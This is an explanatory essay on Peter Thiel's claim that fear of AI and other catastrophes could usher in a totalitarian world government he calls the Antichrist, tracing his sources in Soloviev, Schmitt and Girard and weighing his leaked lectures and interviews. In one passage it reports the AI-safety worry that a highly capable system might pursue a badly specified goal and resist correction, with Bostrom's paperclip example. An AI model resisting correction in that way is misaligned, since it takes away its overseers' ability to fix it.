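# Peter Thiel's Antichrist argument: fear of AI as a path to world government

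## What is Thiel's claim, and how do we know what Thiel said?

Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, argues that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government that nobody can escape. He identifies that government, or its leader, with the Antichrist. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the final deceiver who rules the world before Christ returns. Artificial intelligence is one of the catastrophes Thiel has in mind, and he believes some of the people who warn about it are helping to bring the Antichrist to power.

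Thiel stated the idea plainly in a February 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*. He said people who worry about nuclear war, engineered disease or AI should add "a one-world totalitarian government" to their list, since he finds it at least as frightening. He said there was "a lot of truth" to the other dangers, but he objected to the remedy, because stopping a dangerous technology everywhere seems to require an authority that can police everywhere.

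Thiel took his undergraduate and law degrees at Stanford and made his fortune in technology. Smith outlines his career in a profile for Fortune, *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club*. Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and in 2003 he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military, intelligence services and immigration authorities. In 2004 he put $500,000 into Facebook. His venture firm, Founders Fund, backed the London AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it, and he was among those who pledged money to OpenAI at its launch in 2015. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reported that he had also funded Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the AI critics he now attacks.

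Thiel was an early supporter of Donald Trump and a delegate at the 2016 Republican convention. He also helped launch the career of JD Vance, now vice president. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Vance credits Thiel in his 2026 memoir with a large part in his spiritual journey into the Catholic Church. Thiel grew up Lutheran.

### The Bible and existential risk

The word "antichrist" occurs in the Bible only in two letters that tradition ascribes to the apostle John. In 1 John 2:18 the writer reminds readers that they have heard antichrist is coming, and adds that "even now there are many antichrists". The verse doesn't mention a world ruler. That figure comes from other passages, which Thiel and Sam Wolfe collect in *Voyages to the End of the World*, their essay for the conservative religious journal First Things. In Daniel 7 a "little horn" rises among ten kings. In 2 Thessalonians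 2 Paul warns of a "man of sin". In Revelation 13 a beast with seven heads and ten horns comes out of the sea, and nobody may buy or sell without the beast's mark. Early Christian writers such as Hippolytus and Origen took Daniel's tyrant and the New Testament's Antichrist to be the same person, and Thiel uses this combined figure.

Paul also writes, in 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, that something is holding the man of sin back for now. The Greek word for it is *katechon*, "that which restrains". Paul never says what it is, as a theologian noted in an essay for USC Dornsife, and readers have proposed candidates ever since. Thiel found the idea in the work of the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Thiel described it to Cowen as a force that holds back the one-world state, and said he would not put too much weight on it.

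More important to Thiel is a phrase from another of Paul's letters, "peace and safety" (1 Thessalonians 5:3), which he calls the political slogan of the Antichrist. In the letter, people who feel secure say these words just before sudden destruction comes on them, and Paul does not mention the man of sin there. Linking the phrase to the Antichrist is an interpretation, and Thiel's argument needs it because it turns a promise of security into a warning sign.

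Thiel's other terms are secular. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including extinction. Much of its money and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. People in AI safety talk about extinction because they think a system far more capable than its makers might pursue a badly specified goal and resist correction. Another reason is that engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, which they couldn't do if the first serious accident killed everyone. When Thiel jokes to Cowen about "the AI that's going to turn everyone into a paperclip", he is referring to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make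 paperclips uses the whole world, including people, as raw material.

Such fears predate the current AI boom and extend beyond AI. In a conversation recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, Peter Robinson read Thiel a 2003 estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees that humanity had no better than even odds of surviving the century. Thiel took the worry seriously. Asked about AI, he called talk of a "godlike intelligence" nonsense but said that, if he had to score the Silicon Valley debate, the effective altruists "are winning the argument". His example was the armed drone. An enemy can jam the link to a human operator, so every army has a reason to make its drones autonomous.

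Thiel calls destruction of this kind Armageddon, after the place in Revelation 16:16 where the kings of the earth assemble. He treats the Antichrist as a second way for history to go permanently wrong. A totalitarian world government meets the definition of an existential risk because the ruin would be permanent, and Thiel likewise told Robinson that he includes it because "you can't reverse it".

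### The record from 2023 to 2026

Thiel lectured on the Antichrist in Paris in 2023. By October 2026 he had been giving invitation-only lectures on the subject for three years, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026). The two long interviews of 2024 made the argument public. Cowen interviewed him before a live audience in Miami on 21 February. Robinson's interview, dated 8 October, came out as two Hoover Institution episodes. The first covered the end times and technology, and the second covered the Antichrist, with Cardinal Newman and the novelists Vladimir Soloviev and Robert Hugh Benson as guides.

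Thiel gave off-the-record lectures at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin before the San Francisco series, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*. In a June 2025 interview with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel offered what he called a "speculative thesis" about how the Antichrist would take over: "you talk about Armageddon nonstop. You talk about existential risk nonstop." Douthat replied that such a ruler might well use the tools Palantir builds.

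The lectures that made the argument famous followed that autumn. The ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity among technologists, sold out four evenings at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, which said it was only renting out the room. Two accounts from the time show that the series opened on Monday 15 September 2025. SFist (2025) described about 50 protesters outside the club on the opening Monday and said the series would run on the next three Mondays. *Peter Thiel, Jeffrey Epstein, and the Antichrist*, posted by The Nerd Reich that same day, lists the later evenings as 22 September, 29 September and 6 October. Colsy (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*, instead gives 16, 23 and 30 September and 6 October, but the first three dates are Tuesdays, each a day late.

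Thiel and Wolfe published "Voyages to the End of the World" in the November 2025 issue of First Things. The essay is mostly literary criticism. They read Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* and the comics of Alan Moore and Eiichiro Oda as a four-century debate over whether science will summon the Antichrist or suppress him. Thiel also discussed the essay on the journal's podcast, in *Where Is the Antichrist?*.

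Thiel gave more closed talks in 2026, starting in Paris in January, according to Fortune (2026), which cited reports in Le Monde and Politico. In March he lectured in Rome over four days at an undisclosed venue closed to the press, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Thiel Takes His Antichrist Roadshow to Rome* (2026). Italian politicians and Catholic commentators objected, and Thiel responded on 13 July with a second essay written with Wolfe, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*. Most of it is about Pope Benedict XVI, who in Thiel's reading believed that he was living in the end times but said so too quietly. Thiel also lists AI with climate change, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons among the dangers that young people "understand and fear".

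The sequence ended with four lectures in Nashville, on consecutive Mondays from 28 September to 19 October 2026. Motycka estimates in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that they took about six hours in total. AI was more prominent in them than in 2024, when it was one item in a list that also included bioweapons and climate change. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that in Nashville Thiel accused Obama and the pope of exploiting AI's unpopularity, and said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI.

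### How the closed lectures became public

The organisers tried to keep the lectures private. In San Francisco, the ACTS 17 Collective revoked the ticket of an attendee who had revealed details (Giatti, 2025, *ACTS 17 Collective pulls attendee's ticket for Peter Thiel's 'Antichrist' lecture series*, 2 October). Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, recalls surrendering a notebook to guards on the first night in Nashville, along with pens, Bibles and make-up, and never getting the notebook back.

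Recordings leaked anyway, and several newsrooms had them within days of the last San Francisco lecture. Dastin's Reuters story of 9 October 2025, *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’*, drew on both transcripts and audio. The Washington Post obtained audio of the whole series, and an anonymous source gave tapes to the Guardian, according to Arc, a magazine about religion and politics. Reason, a libertarian magazine, also acquired recordings and quoted from each lecture in turn in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, checked transcripts against the audio for *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*, but agreed not to release the audio.

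The recordings are very likely genuine. The outlets had the audio, and they range from hostile to fairly sympathetic. They may all have had the same leaker, however, so they don't count as several independent witnesses. When the Post asked Thiel's spokesman about a passage in which Thiel offered to hear out anyone who would seriously argue that Trump is the Antichrist, the spokesman explained what Thiel had meant and did not deny that he had said it.

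In 2026 Politico obtained recordings of the Nashville lectures of 28 September and 5 October. Thiel's representatives did not respond to its request for comment. The fullest account of the evenings of 12 and 19 October comes from an attendee, in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026).

### How much weight a quotation can bear

The best evidence for Thiel's position is his two First Things essays and his on-the-record interviews with Cowen, Robinson and Douthat. The interviews are more useful for the argument about AI, because Thiel answers direct questions and readers can check the context. He wrote the essays with a co-author, and they rely largely on hints about other writers. Thiel's general claim is that fear of catastrophe could lead to a world government, which would be as bad as the catastrophe, and the evidence that he holds this view is all published.

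The leaked recordings are good evidence that Thiel said a given phrase but weaker evidence of what he applied it to, because journalists chose the extracts and sometimes trimmed them. For example, reports differ on whom he meant by the best-known phrase, "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In Reason's version, from the second San Francisco lecture, they are people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, who "argue for world government to stop science", though Reason's editors supplied some of the connecting words in brackets. The Week's *Religion*, summarising Nitasha Tiku's report in the Washington Post, says Thiel applied the phrase to critics of technology, AI and financial innovation in general, a much larger group, most of whom have never asked for a world government. Reason's wording is closer to the tape, so it is the better evidence. The line that the Antichrist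 of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" also comes from the leak, from the first lecture, as does most of Thiel's sharpest language about AI's critics. On the record with Cowen, he criticised Bostrom and Thunberg by name but in milder terms.

Press summaries and attendees' recollections are the weakest evidence, and some contain errors. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that Thiel had been developing the theory "for nearly a year", though he had laid it out for Cowen more than two years before. Smith's Fortune profile carries a notice that generative AI helped with the first draft and that an editor checked the facts. VisuNews calls Thiel a crank, but the San Francisco transcripts support part of its account of the third Nashville lecture. The attendee describes a talk on the "velocity" of the Antichrist in which Thiel waved cash at the audience and gave it away. In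 the transcripts, Thiel announces the same topic and hands $200 to a stranger in the room. At least some of the Nashville material was therefore repeated from San Francisco, so the 2025 recordings can be used to partly check accounts of the evenings for which only recollections have appeared.

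## What did Thiel take from Soloviev, Schmitt and Girard?

Thiel discusses his main sources in published essays and on-the-record interviews, so this part of the argument depends much less on leaked recordings. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Soloviev gave him the picture of an Antichrist whom almost everyone admires. Carl Schmitt gave him the fear of a politically united world and the idea that some power might hold it back. René Girard, the French theorist whose reading group Thiel attended at Stanford in the early 1990s, gave him a reason to think human violence could end the world. Schmitt and Girard disagree about whether force can delay that end, and Thiel has never fully settled the disagreement.

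### Soloviev's emperor

Ehlen (2025), in *W. S. Solowjow*, dates the tale to around New Year 1900, when Soloviev sensed he would soon die. The tale closes a set of dialogues about war, progress and the end of history.

Soloviev's *A Short Story of the Anti-Christ* (1900) is set mainly in the twenty-first century, after Europe has thrown off fifty years of Asian rule and formed a United States of Europe. Its main character is a brilliant man of thirty-three, an ascetic and philanthropist who believes in God but loves only himself. He regards Christ as his forerunner. He reasons that Christ divided people into good and evil, whereas he himself will unite them by giving everyone what they need. When no sign from heaven comes, he begins to fear that Christ may be the real saviour, and he jumps off a cliff. An unseen force throws him back. A voice calls him its only son and offers to help him,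 asking nothing in return. The next day he starts writing *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. The book pleases everyone, though a few pious readers ask why it never mentions Christ. Other Christians tell them that the omission is a good thing.

The men who run Europe fear that its quarrelling parties will start another war, so they decide to put one man in charge. They choose the author, a trained artilleryman and "rich capitalist" with friends in finance and the army. A congress in Berlin elects him president for life and then, without a vote, makes him Roman Emperor. He proclaims eternal peace, which he will enforce with a power greater than all others combined. Parties that support him push other governments into joining, a small army subdues the rest, and within a year he rules the world. In the second year he abolishes hunger. In the third, a magician called Apollonius,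 who combines Western science with Eastern mysticism, entertains the satisfied public with miracles.

The emperor then summons more than three thousand Christian delegates to Jerusalem and asks what they value most in Christianity. When nobody answers, he guesses, and offers the Catholics the pope's return to Rome, the Orthodox a museum of Christian antiquities, and the Protestants an institute for free study of the Bible, funded with one and a half million marks a year. Most delegates join him on the platform. He asks the few who stay behind what they want. Elder John, the leader of the Orthodox among them, answers that they value "Christ himself" and asks the emperor to confess Christ. The emperor says nothing, and his face changes. John cries out that the emperor is the Antichrist, and a thunderbolt kills John. Pope Peter II excommunicates the emperor and falls dead too.

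Both men later come back to life, and the remnants of the three churches unite at night in the hills near Jericho. The Jews, who had taken the emperor for their Messiah, revolt when they discover that he isn't circumcised. A volcano swallows him and his army, and Christ returns.

Thiel mainly takes from Soloviev the portrait of the Antichrist as a benefactor. In the second of his Hoover Institution (2024) interviews, he said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist". He also complained that Soloviev's story has a plot hole because it barely explains how one man comes to rule the world. Thiel fills that hole with fear of catastrophe. The European leaders in Soloviev's story also act partly from fear, but they fear an ordinary war.

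The tale gives much less support to the idea that the Antichrist will stop science. In Soloviev's twenty-first century, material progress speeds up, the emperor's closest ally is a master of applied science, and the emperor forbids no research except vivisection. Elder John does not object to a world government either. He says that Christians will accept the emperor with love if he confesses Christ. The theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar likewise thought that the danger of Soloviev's Antichrist lay in his willingness to absorb Christianity into a larger scheme as one good thing among others. Soloviev had worked for universal peace and tried to reconcile religion with science, so he was partly criticising his own hopes. Thiel can fairly reply that a man who wanted such total power would never make the confession Elder John asks for, but that is a political conclusion he adds to a story about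 faith.

### Benedict XVI and Hans Küng

In "The Pope and the Antichrist", their 2026 essay for First Things, Thiel and Wolfe use the tale against Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who taught at the University of Tübingen from 1960 to 1996. Küng's World Ethos project sought common ground among religions as a condition of world peace, and it set the agenda for the 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Joseph Ratzinger, who taught beside Küng in the late 1960s and later became Pope Benedict XVI, privately suspected him of being the Antichrist.

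Thiel and Wolfe build the case from hints. Soloviev's emperor receives an honorary doctorate from Tübingen, a detail Ratzinger mentioned in a 1988 New York lecture and again in a 2007 book. That year Benedict also invited a cardinal to speak to the Vatican's leaders about Soloviev's Antichrist, and praised the talk as a precise diagnosis of the times. The philosopher Robert Spaemann, a close friend of Benedict's, had attacked Küng's World Ethos in a 1996 essay. He described Küng's "reasonable middle path" between every pair of extremes, which Thiel and Wolfe compare with the emperor's book that satisfies all sides at once. When Ratzinger debated the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in 2004, he referred readers to Spaemann's essay instead of answering Küng himself.

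The hints show that Benedict took the Antichrist seriously and thought little of World Ethos, but not that he connected the two as Thiel and Wolfe suggest. Thiel and Wolfe admit that he never named a suspect, and by their own account he used the Tübingen detail in 1988 to introduce an attack on two other scholars, Martin Dibelius and Rudolf Bultmann. They quote nothing from Küng that calls for a world government. Their essay links him to the emperor mainly through Küng's hope for peace, which they set beside the emperor's boast that he will bring peace where Christ brought the sword.

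AI regulation plays no part in Thiel and Wolfe's essay, which mentions AI only once, in the list of dangers that frighten the young. Fortune nevertheless wrote that the essay's Antichrist resembles "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel". Thiel and Wolfe call the idea of an Antichrist at work in a university "antiquated and silly", because the world no longer listens to academics. Any link between Soloviev's benefactor and AI safety has to come from Thiel's interviews and lectures.

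### Schmitt's restrainer

Schmitt held that politics begins when people divide into friends and enemies over questions they can't settle. Thiel explains in his 2007 essay *The Straussian Moment* that, on this view, a world state could not be political, because it would include everyone and so have no enemy. Humanity might still give up politics and live under a single economic and technical organisation, and Schmitt asked who would hold the "frightening power" of running it. He feared it would be the Antichrist, who would offer people comfort and security and relieve them of every serious decision.

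The *katechon* was Schmitt's answer to this fear. In *The Nomos of the Earth*, his 1950 book on international law, he credited the empire of medieval Christendom with the power to "restrain the appearance of the Antichrist" and so delay the end of the age. *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) quotes this passage and another from Schmitt's private notebook, where he wrote that only the *katechon* allowed him to make sense of history as a Christian. For the modern world, Schmitt wanted a balance among several large, independent blocs with no authority above them.

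Schmitt had already made one disastrous choice of restrainer by supporting Hitler. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and published a prominent defence of the Night of the Long Knives, Hitler's murder of his rivals in 1934. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and lifelong peace activist, discussed this record at a Stanford conference in 1996. Bullard recounts in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* that Palaver argued Schmitt had supported Hitler out of fear of "the satanic unification of the world". Hitler's crimes then helped bring about the United Nations, the kind of global institution Schmitt most wanted to prevent. Thiel, who was 28, hurried over to introduce himself after the talk. He already knew of Schmitt, but he learned of the material on the Antichrist and the *katechon*, much of it not yet available in English, through Palaver's work.

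Thiel seems to have learned from the example. On Conversations with Tyler (2024), he warned that there is always a risk that "the katechon becomes the Antichrist". A power that can stop a world empire needs armies and intelligence services that reach everywhere, and it could use them to build a world empire itself. The United States is the obvious case because it is strong enough to be a candidate for both roles. According to Bullard, Thiel declined to say whether Donald Trump might be the katechon, and by February 2025 he was handing out T-shirts that read "Don't Immanentize the Katechon", a warning against trying to build the restrainer in this world.

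Palaver agrees that Thiel sees a danger here that Schmitt did not. He cites a council under Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, which in March 2024 declared Russia's invasion of Ukraine a holy war and called Russia a *katechon*. Still, Thiel's caution leaves the idea with little practical use. If nobody can safely say which power is the restrainer, voters and governments can't use the concept to decide whom to support.

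A second difficulty is that Schmitt and Thiel want different things restrained. Schmitt's restrainer holds back something like the lawlessness described in the biblical letter. The philosopher Jacob Taubes, whom Critical Legal Thinking's *Carl Schmitt* (2018) quotes, thought Schmitt cared only that the state should survive and chaos should not rise to the top. Thiel, by contrast, wants protection from a state with too much control. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow argues that the lust for power and the lawlessness that feeds it need restraining, and that a powerful state is only one place to find them. He reads Thiel and Wolfe's earlier essay, "Voyages to the End of the World", as casting the technology entrepreneur as the *katechon*, who keeps inventions moving too fast for any world authority to capture. Farrow asks why anyone should trust entrepreneurs who collect data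 on everyone and build private domains of their own.

Farrow also rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. He says the Bible foretells both, because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end in it. Thiel does not appear to have replied to Farrow, but he had told Robinson in 2024 that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first, the world state fails, and Armageddon follows anyway. This order supports Thiel's argument in one respect, since it implies that a world government would not bring the safety it promised. But it also means that the two dangers are stages of one story, and that Thiel departs from that story when he looks for a way to avoid both.

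### Girard's apocalypse

In Girard's mimetic theory, people learn what to want by copying one another, so they come to want the same things and become rivals. As the rivalry spreads, it threatens the group with a war of everyone against everyone. The conflict ends when the crowd, its members still copying one another, turns on a single person and kills or expels him. The survivors take the peace that follows as proof that the victim was guilty. Girard believed that religious and political institutions grew out of such killings, and that myths concealed the victim's innocence.

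Girard thought the Gospels exposed scapegoating by telling of a collective killing from the side of an innocent victim. Once people understand that scapegoats are innocent, killing one no longer unites them as it used to. In *Battling to the End*, a late book of conversations with Benoît Chantre, Girard argues that humanity has therefore lost its oldest way of stopping violence, while its weapons have become far more destructive. When Chantre asked why history had to turn apocalyptic, Girard answered, "Because the Gospels say so and because the fact has become so obvious" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *The Revelation Failed*). The alternative he saw was the Kingdom of God, which people could reach only by giving up violence.

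Thiel applied Girard's theory to nuclear weapons in his 2007 essay, arguing that countries want the bomb partly because others have it, so nobody can count on a stable standoff among a few powers. He also takes from Girard a reason to fear a world state. He told Robinson that a united humanity would be the largest crowd of all, with "no outside left", and that the Bible teaches people to distrust crowds. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* gives a sympathetic account of the link between rivalry and a world state, in which a society that has lost the religious means of calming envy and rivalry turns to surveillance and a false unanimity. According to Bullard's reconstruction of Thiel's 2023 Paris lecture, based on attendees' accounts, Thiel expected such a regime to end in an explosion of pent-up violence.

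Girard also wrote about the Antichrist directly, in *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*. His Antichrist boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised and failed to bring. This figure resembles Soloviev's emperor, and Thiel took from it the idea of an Antichrist who seems more Christian than Christ. But in the passage that d'Ancona quotes, exaggerated concern for victims leads to a return of pagan practices, among which Girard counted abortion and euthanasia. He doesn't mention a world state there.

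Scholars who knew Girard think Thiel makes Girard's ideas too similar to Schmitt's. Leslie, a member of the same Stanford reading group, points out in *From Philosophy to Power* that Girard rejected Schmitt in *Battling to the End* with the words "His cause is lost". He also argues that Thiel treats people as violent by nature, whereas Girard called the capacity for imitation "intrinsically good" because it makes love and heroism possible as well as rivalry. Leslie's account of Girard is well supported, but he is less convincing when he treats a passage from the historian Oswald Spengler, which Thiel left in German, as a coded call for authoritarian rule.

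Palaver disagrees with Thiel about what to do. In Paris, Thiel said that Girard did not really give practical advice. Palaver corrected him from the audience, saying that Girard told young people to go to church when they asked him what they should do. Thiel accepted this and has repeated the advice in later lectures and interviews. They have kept arguing in private, and in August 2025 Palaver hosted Thiel at the University of Innsbruck for a two-day rehearsal of the San Francisco lectures.

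He still thinks that Thiel gives the *katechon* too much importance. Palaver notes that in the French edition of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*, Girard suggested that the world had survived perhaps above all because some individuals refuse to retaliate, a remark missing from the English translation. But Girard also saw some value in political order. He admitted elsewhere that without some remnant of the old restraints "nothing would stand in the way of absolute violence", which is close to what Schmitt believed. Thiel therefore has some support in Girard for wanting a restrainer, but not for resting most of his hopes on one.

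### The Straussian Moment

Thiel had combined Schmitt and Girard by 2004, when he presented "The Straussian Moment" at a small Stanford seminar that he paid for. Girard and Palaver took part. The title refers to Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who believed that great writers hide dangerous truths from most of their readers. Botz-Bornstein observes in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism* that Thiel relied mainly on one work by Schmitt, three by Strauss and one by Girard, and that he deliberately left his conclusion open.

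Thiel starts from the attacks of 11 September 2001. He writes that Western governments had assumed prosperity makes people peaceful, yet Osama bin Laden was a rich man fighting for religion. Schmitt would have called for a crusade in return. Thiel argues against this with Girard's theory that enemies come to resemble each other, so a West that fought with bin Laden's ferocity would lose what distinguished it. Nuclear weapons also make Schmitt's remedies too dangerous. Thiel then turns to Strauss for a quieter way to defend the West, through means that a democracy does not openly debate.

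Thiel then recommends Echelon, which he describes as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services, over the speeches of the United Nations. He calls it "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". The essay begins with a poem in which Tennyson looks forward to a "Federation of the world", and Thiel says that he and Tennyson differ only about means. He is therefore accepting the goal of a united world and proposing that intelligence services bring it about.

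This is hard to reconcile with his later warnings about a state that watches everyone. Leslie reads the passage as Thiel's own programme and connects it with Palantir, which Thiel had co-founded the year before the seminar. A milder reading is possible, because the passage belongs to Thiel's account of Strauss, and he goes on to doubt whether Strauss's approach can succeed. He ends by advising Christian leaders to choose peace "in every close case". But he doubts the approach because he thinks the truth about human violence will come out and such an order would not last. He never objects that it might become a tyranny. Girard was harsher about empires. Palaver reports that Girard considered peace through domination a worn-out falsehood, whether Roman, Soviet or American.

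When Bullard asked Palaver which side Thiel was on, Palaver said Thiel seemed to have a stake in both, and traced this to a fear of death and terrorism. He added that "if your main thing is seeking protection, you play with fire."

### "Peace and safety"

"The Straussian Moment" also contains an early version of the Antichrist's slogan. Summarising Schmitt and the medieval tradition behind him, Thiel writes that the Antichrist will seduce people with a promise of "peace and security", another translation of the words in 1 Thessalonians 5:3. The link between these words and the Antichrist is therefore older than Thiel's lectures and has a tradition behind it, but the usual reading of the verse takes them simply as false assurance.

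The two letters to the Thessalonians, which Thiel reads together, may not share an author. Some scholars date 2 Thessalonians to decades after Paul, while others date it early. Palaver believes its theology is not Paul's, whichever date is right. He takes the verse in 1 Thessalonians as a warning against anyone who promises security, and points out that the *katechon*, or restrainer, makes that promise too. On his reading, the verse counts against the restrainer as much as against the world state, and it also counts against a company that sells surveillance as protection.

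Thiel has partly answered this. He told Robinson in the Hoover Institution interview that there is "nothing wrong with peace and safety", but that the words have far more power over people when the alternative is the destruction of everything. This claim about how frightened people behave in modern politics needs evidence from politics, because there is nothing about it in the verse.

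## How is fear of AI supposed to produce a world government?

Thiel sees the same gap in the plot of Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World* as in Soloviev's. He told Robinson in the second Hoover Institution interview that in both books the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, and people simply submit. Thiel doesn't blame the novelists, because nobody in 1900 feared weapons that could destroy everything, as people have since 1945. So in his version "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon".

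He gave the steps of this argument in scattered remarks across the two interviews. Put in order, they make four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can now destroy the world with their own technology. Until 1945, Thiel said, "the world was just too big a place". He now adds engineered disease and AI-guided weapons to nuclear bombs.
2. Frightened people conclude that only a global authority can control such technology. Thiel calls a one-world state "the implicit solution" to the usual list of existential risks.
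3. An authority able to stop dangerous science everywhere would be totalitarian, and nobody could leave it. To keep people from programming a forbidden AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Life there would be like "East Germany with no escape".
4. A society without growth turns zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only if another loses. Thiel expects such a society to become "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian".
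5. Constant talk of Armageddon therefore opens the way to the Antichrist.

The fourth premise could hold without a world state, since a single country that gave up new technology might turn authoritarian. The conclusion describes a route to tyranny but includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to take it.

Thiel also argues that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, "because no one's worried about it". He told Robinson that newspapers discuss the end of the world freely, but anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds like they come from another planet. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater than the ones people already study.

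### "One world or none"

Thiel's historical evidence for the second premise comes from the 1940s. "Voyages to the End of the World", his First Things essay with Wolfe, starts with Wendell Willkie, a former Republican presidential candidate whose 1943 bestseller *One World* argued for world government. *One World or None*, a short propaganda film from 1946, demanded worldwide UN control of atomic energy. "The choice is clear," its narrator says. "It is life or death." J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without a world government.

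Thiel told Robinson that "One world or none?" and "Antichrist or Armageddon?" are the same question. The film's wording suggests there are only two options, and since nobody wants "none", people choose one world. The biblical wording makes both options sound bad, so people look for a third, which is why he thinks the religious language "sounds crazier, but it's actually more hopeful".

The essay's main illustration is Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), set in a Cold War that seems about to turn nuclear. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire and former crime-fighter, builds a giant fake alien and drops it on New York, killing millions. The Americans and Soviets form a world government to defend the planet. The vigilante Rorschach discovers the trick and wants to expose it even if war follows, so the superhuman Doctor Manhattan kills him. Thiel and Wolfe call Veidt a type of Antichrist, because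 he knows that the way to get power is to frighten people about the future.

Thiel and Wolfe prefer Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, which begins eight hundred years after a world government took over. That government hides old technology like ours and orders the execution of the scientist who reveals it. Readers who see the minutes before a nuclear war in Moore's story may think Veidt's bargain is worth taking. Oda shows what people might get in return. In Thiel and Wolfe's account, a Christian asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". They don't describe this third way and say only that Oda still has to reveal it.

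The illustrations fit the premise less well than Thiel and Wolfe suggest. In *Watchmen*, decades of real nuclear dread don't unite the superpowers, and Veidt needs a massacre and an invented enemy from space to do it. The actual campaign for a world government faded as the Cold War began, as Thiel and Wolfe acknowledge. In the eighty years since the film, the world has had deterrence, treaties and inspections, but neither a single government nor a nuclear war. This supports Thiel's belief that a third way can exist, but counts against his belief that fear of destruction drives people towards a world state.

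### The stagnation thesis

The fourth premise rests on Thiel's claim that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. In the first Hoover Institution interview, he contrasted rapid progress in the "world of bits" with much slower progress in the "world of atoms", where people once expected flying cars, supersonic travel and cures for most diseases. He measures the slowdown by living standards, and says the average millennial has a harder time than their parents did at the same age. By his rough calculation, if science advances as fast as it did in 1924 but employs a hundred times as many PhDs, the average PhD achieves about 1% of what one did then.

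Thiel accepts several explanations for the slowdown in scientific progress, including overregulation, bad schools and Tyler Cowen's suggestion that scientists made the easy discoveries first. But he has come to stress fear. In his account, after the atomic bomb people began to see science as a trap humanity was building for itself, and they slowed down. He sees fear of AI as the latest case of a fear that has already held back progress for half a century.

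He also conceded to Robinson that the slowdown may have saved lives. In a world as advanced as the one in *The Jetsons*, he said, "we might not even be sitting here". He described the claim that stagnation leads to tyranny as an intuition and offered no evidence for it. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and remains a democracy. Slow growth is milder than no growth, so Japan's example doesn't refute his claim, but it suggests that a society can tolerate a good deal of stagnation before turning authoritarian.

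### Tools a world authority could use

In the leaked San Francisco lectures, Thiel argued that much of the apparatus of a world state already exists. The Nerd Reich quotes him describing "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" that governments have built since about 2000. His examples include the Patriot Act, the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy, the SWIFT messaging network banks use for international payments, and the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities exchange information about foreigners' accounts. According to Reason, he connected all this with the mark of the beast in Revelation.

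As another kind of evidence, Thiel told Douthat on the record that other countries tend to follow the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so an American refusal can stop a product almost everywhere. He said nobody could design a modular reactor and just build it in Argentina.

Thiel's better example is the financial system. Over about twenty-five years, governments made it much harder to hide money anywhere in the world, without founding a world state. But they were chasing tax evaders and terrorists, and Thiel says they built the system during "relative peace and safety". The example therefore shows that global monitoring is possible, but it shows little about whether fear of extinction would produce it. The system also has gaps. Thiel mentions Bitcoin and Tether, and notes that the United States stays outside the Common Reporting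 Standard.

The regulator example is weaker, because a country that defers to Washington can stop doing so. Argentina is also an odd choice, because its atomic energy commission began building a small modular reactor of its own design, CAREM, in 2014, although the project has had long delays and funding shortages.

### The argument without theology

None of the premises depends on the Bible. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and writes as a friend, treats the Antichrist as a model for thinking about a world state of total "safety", which a reader can use without taking the biblical prophecy literally.

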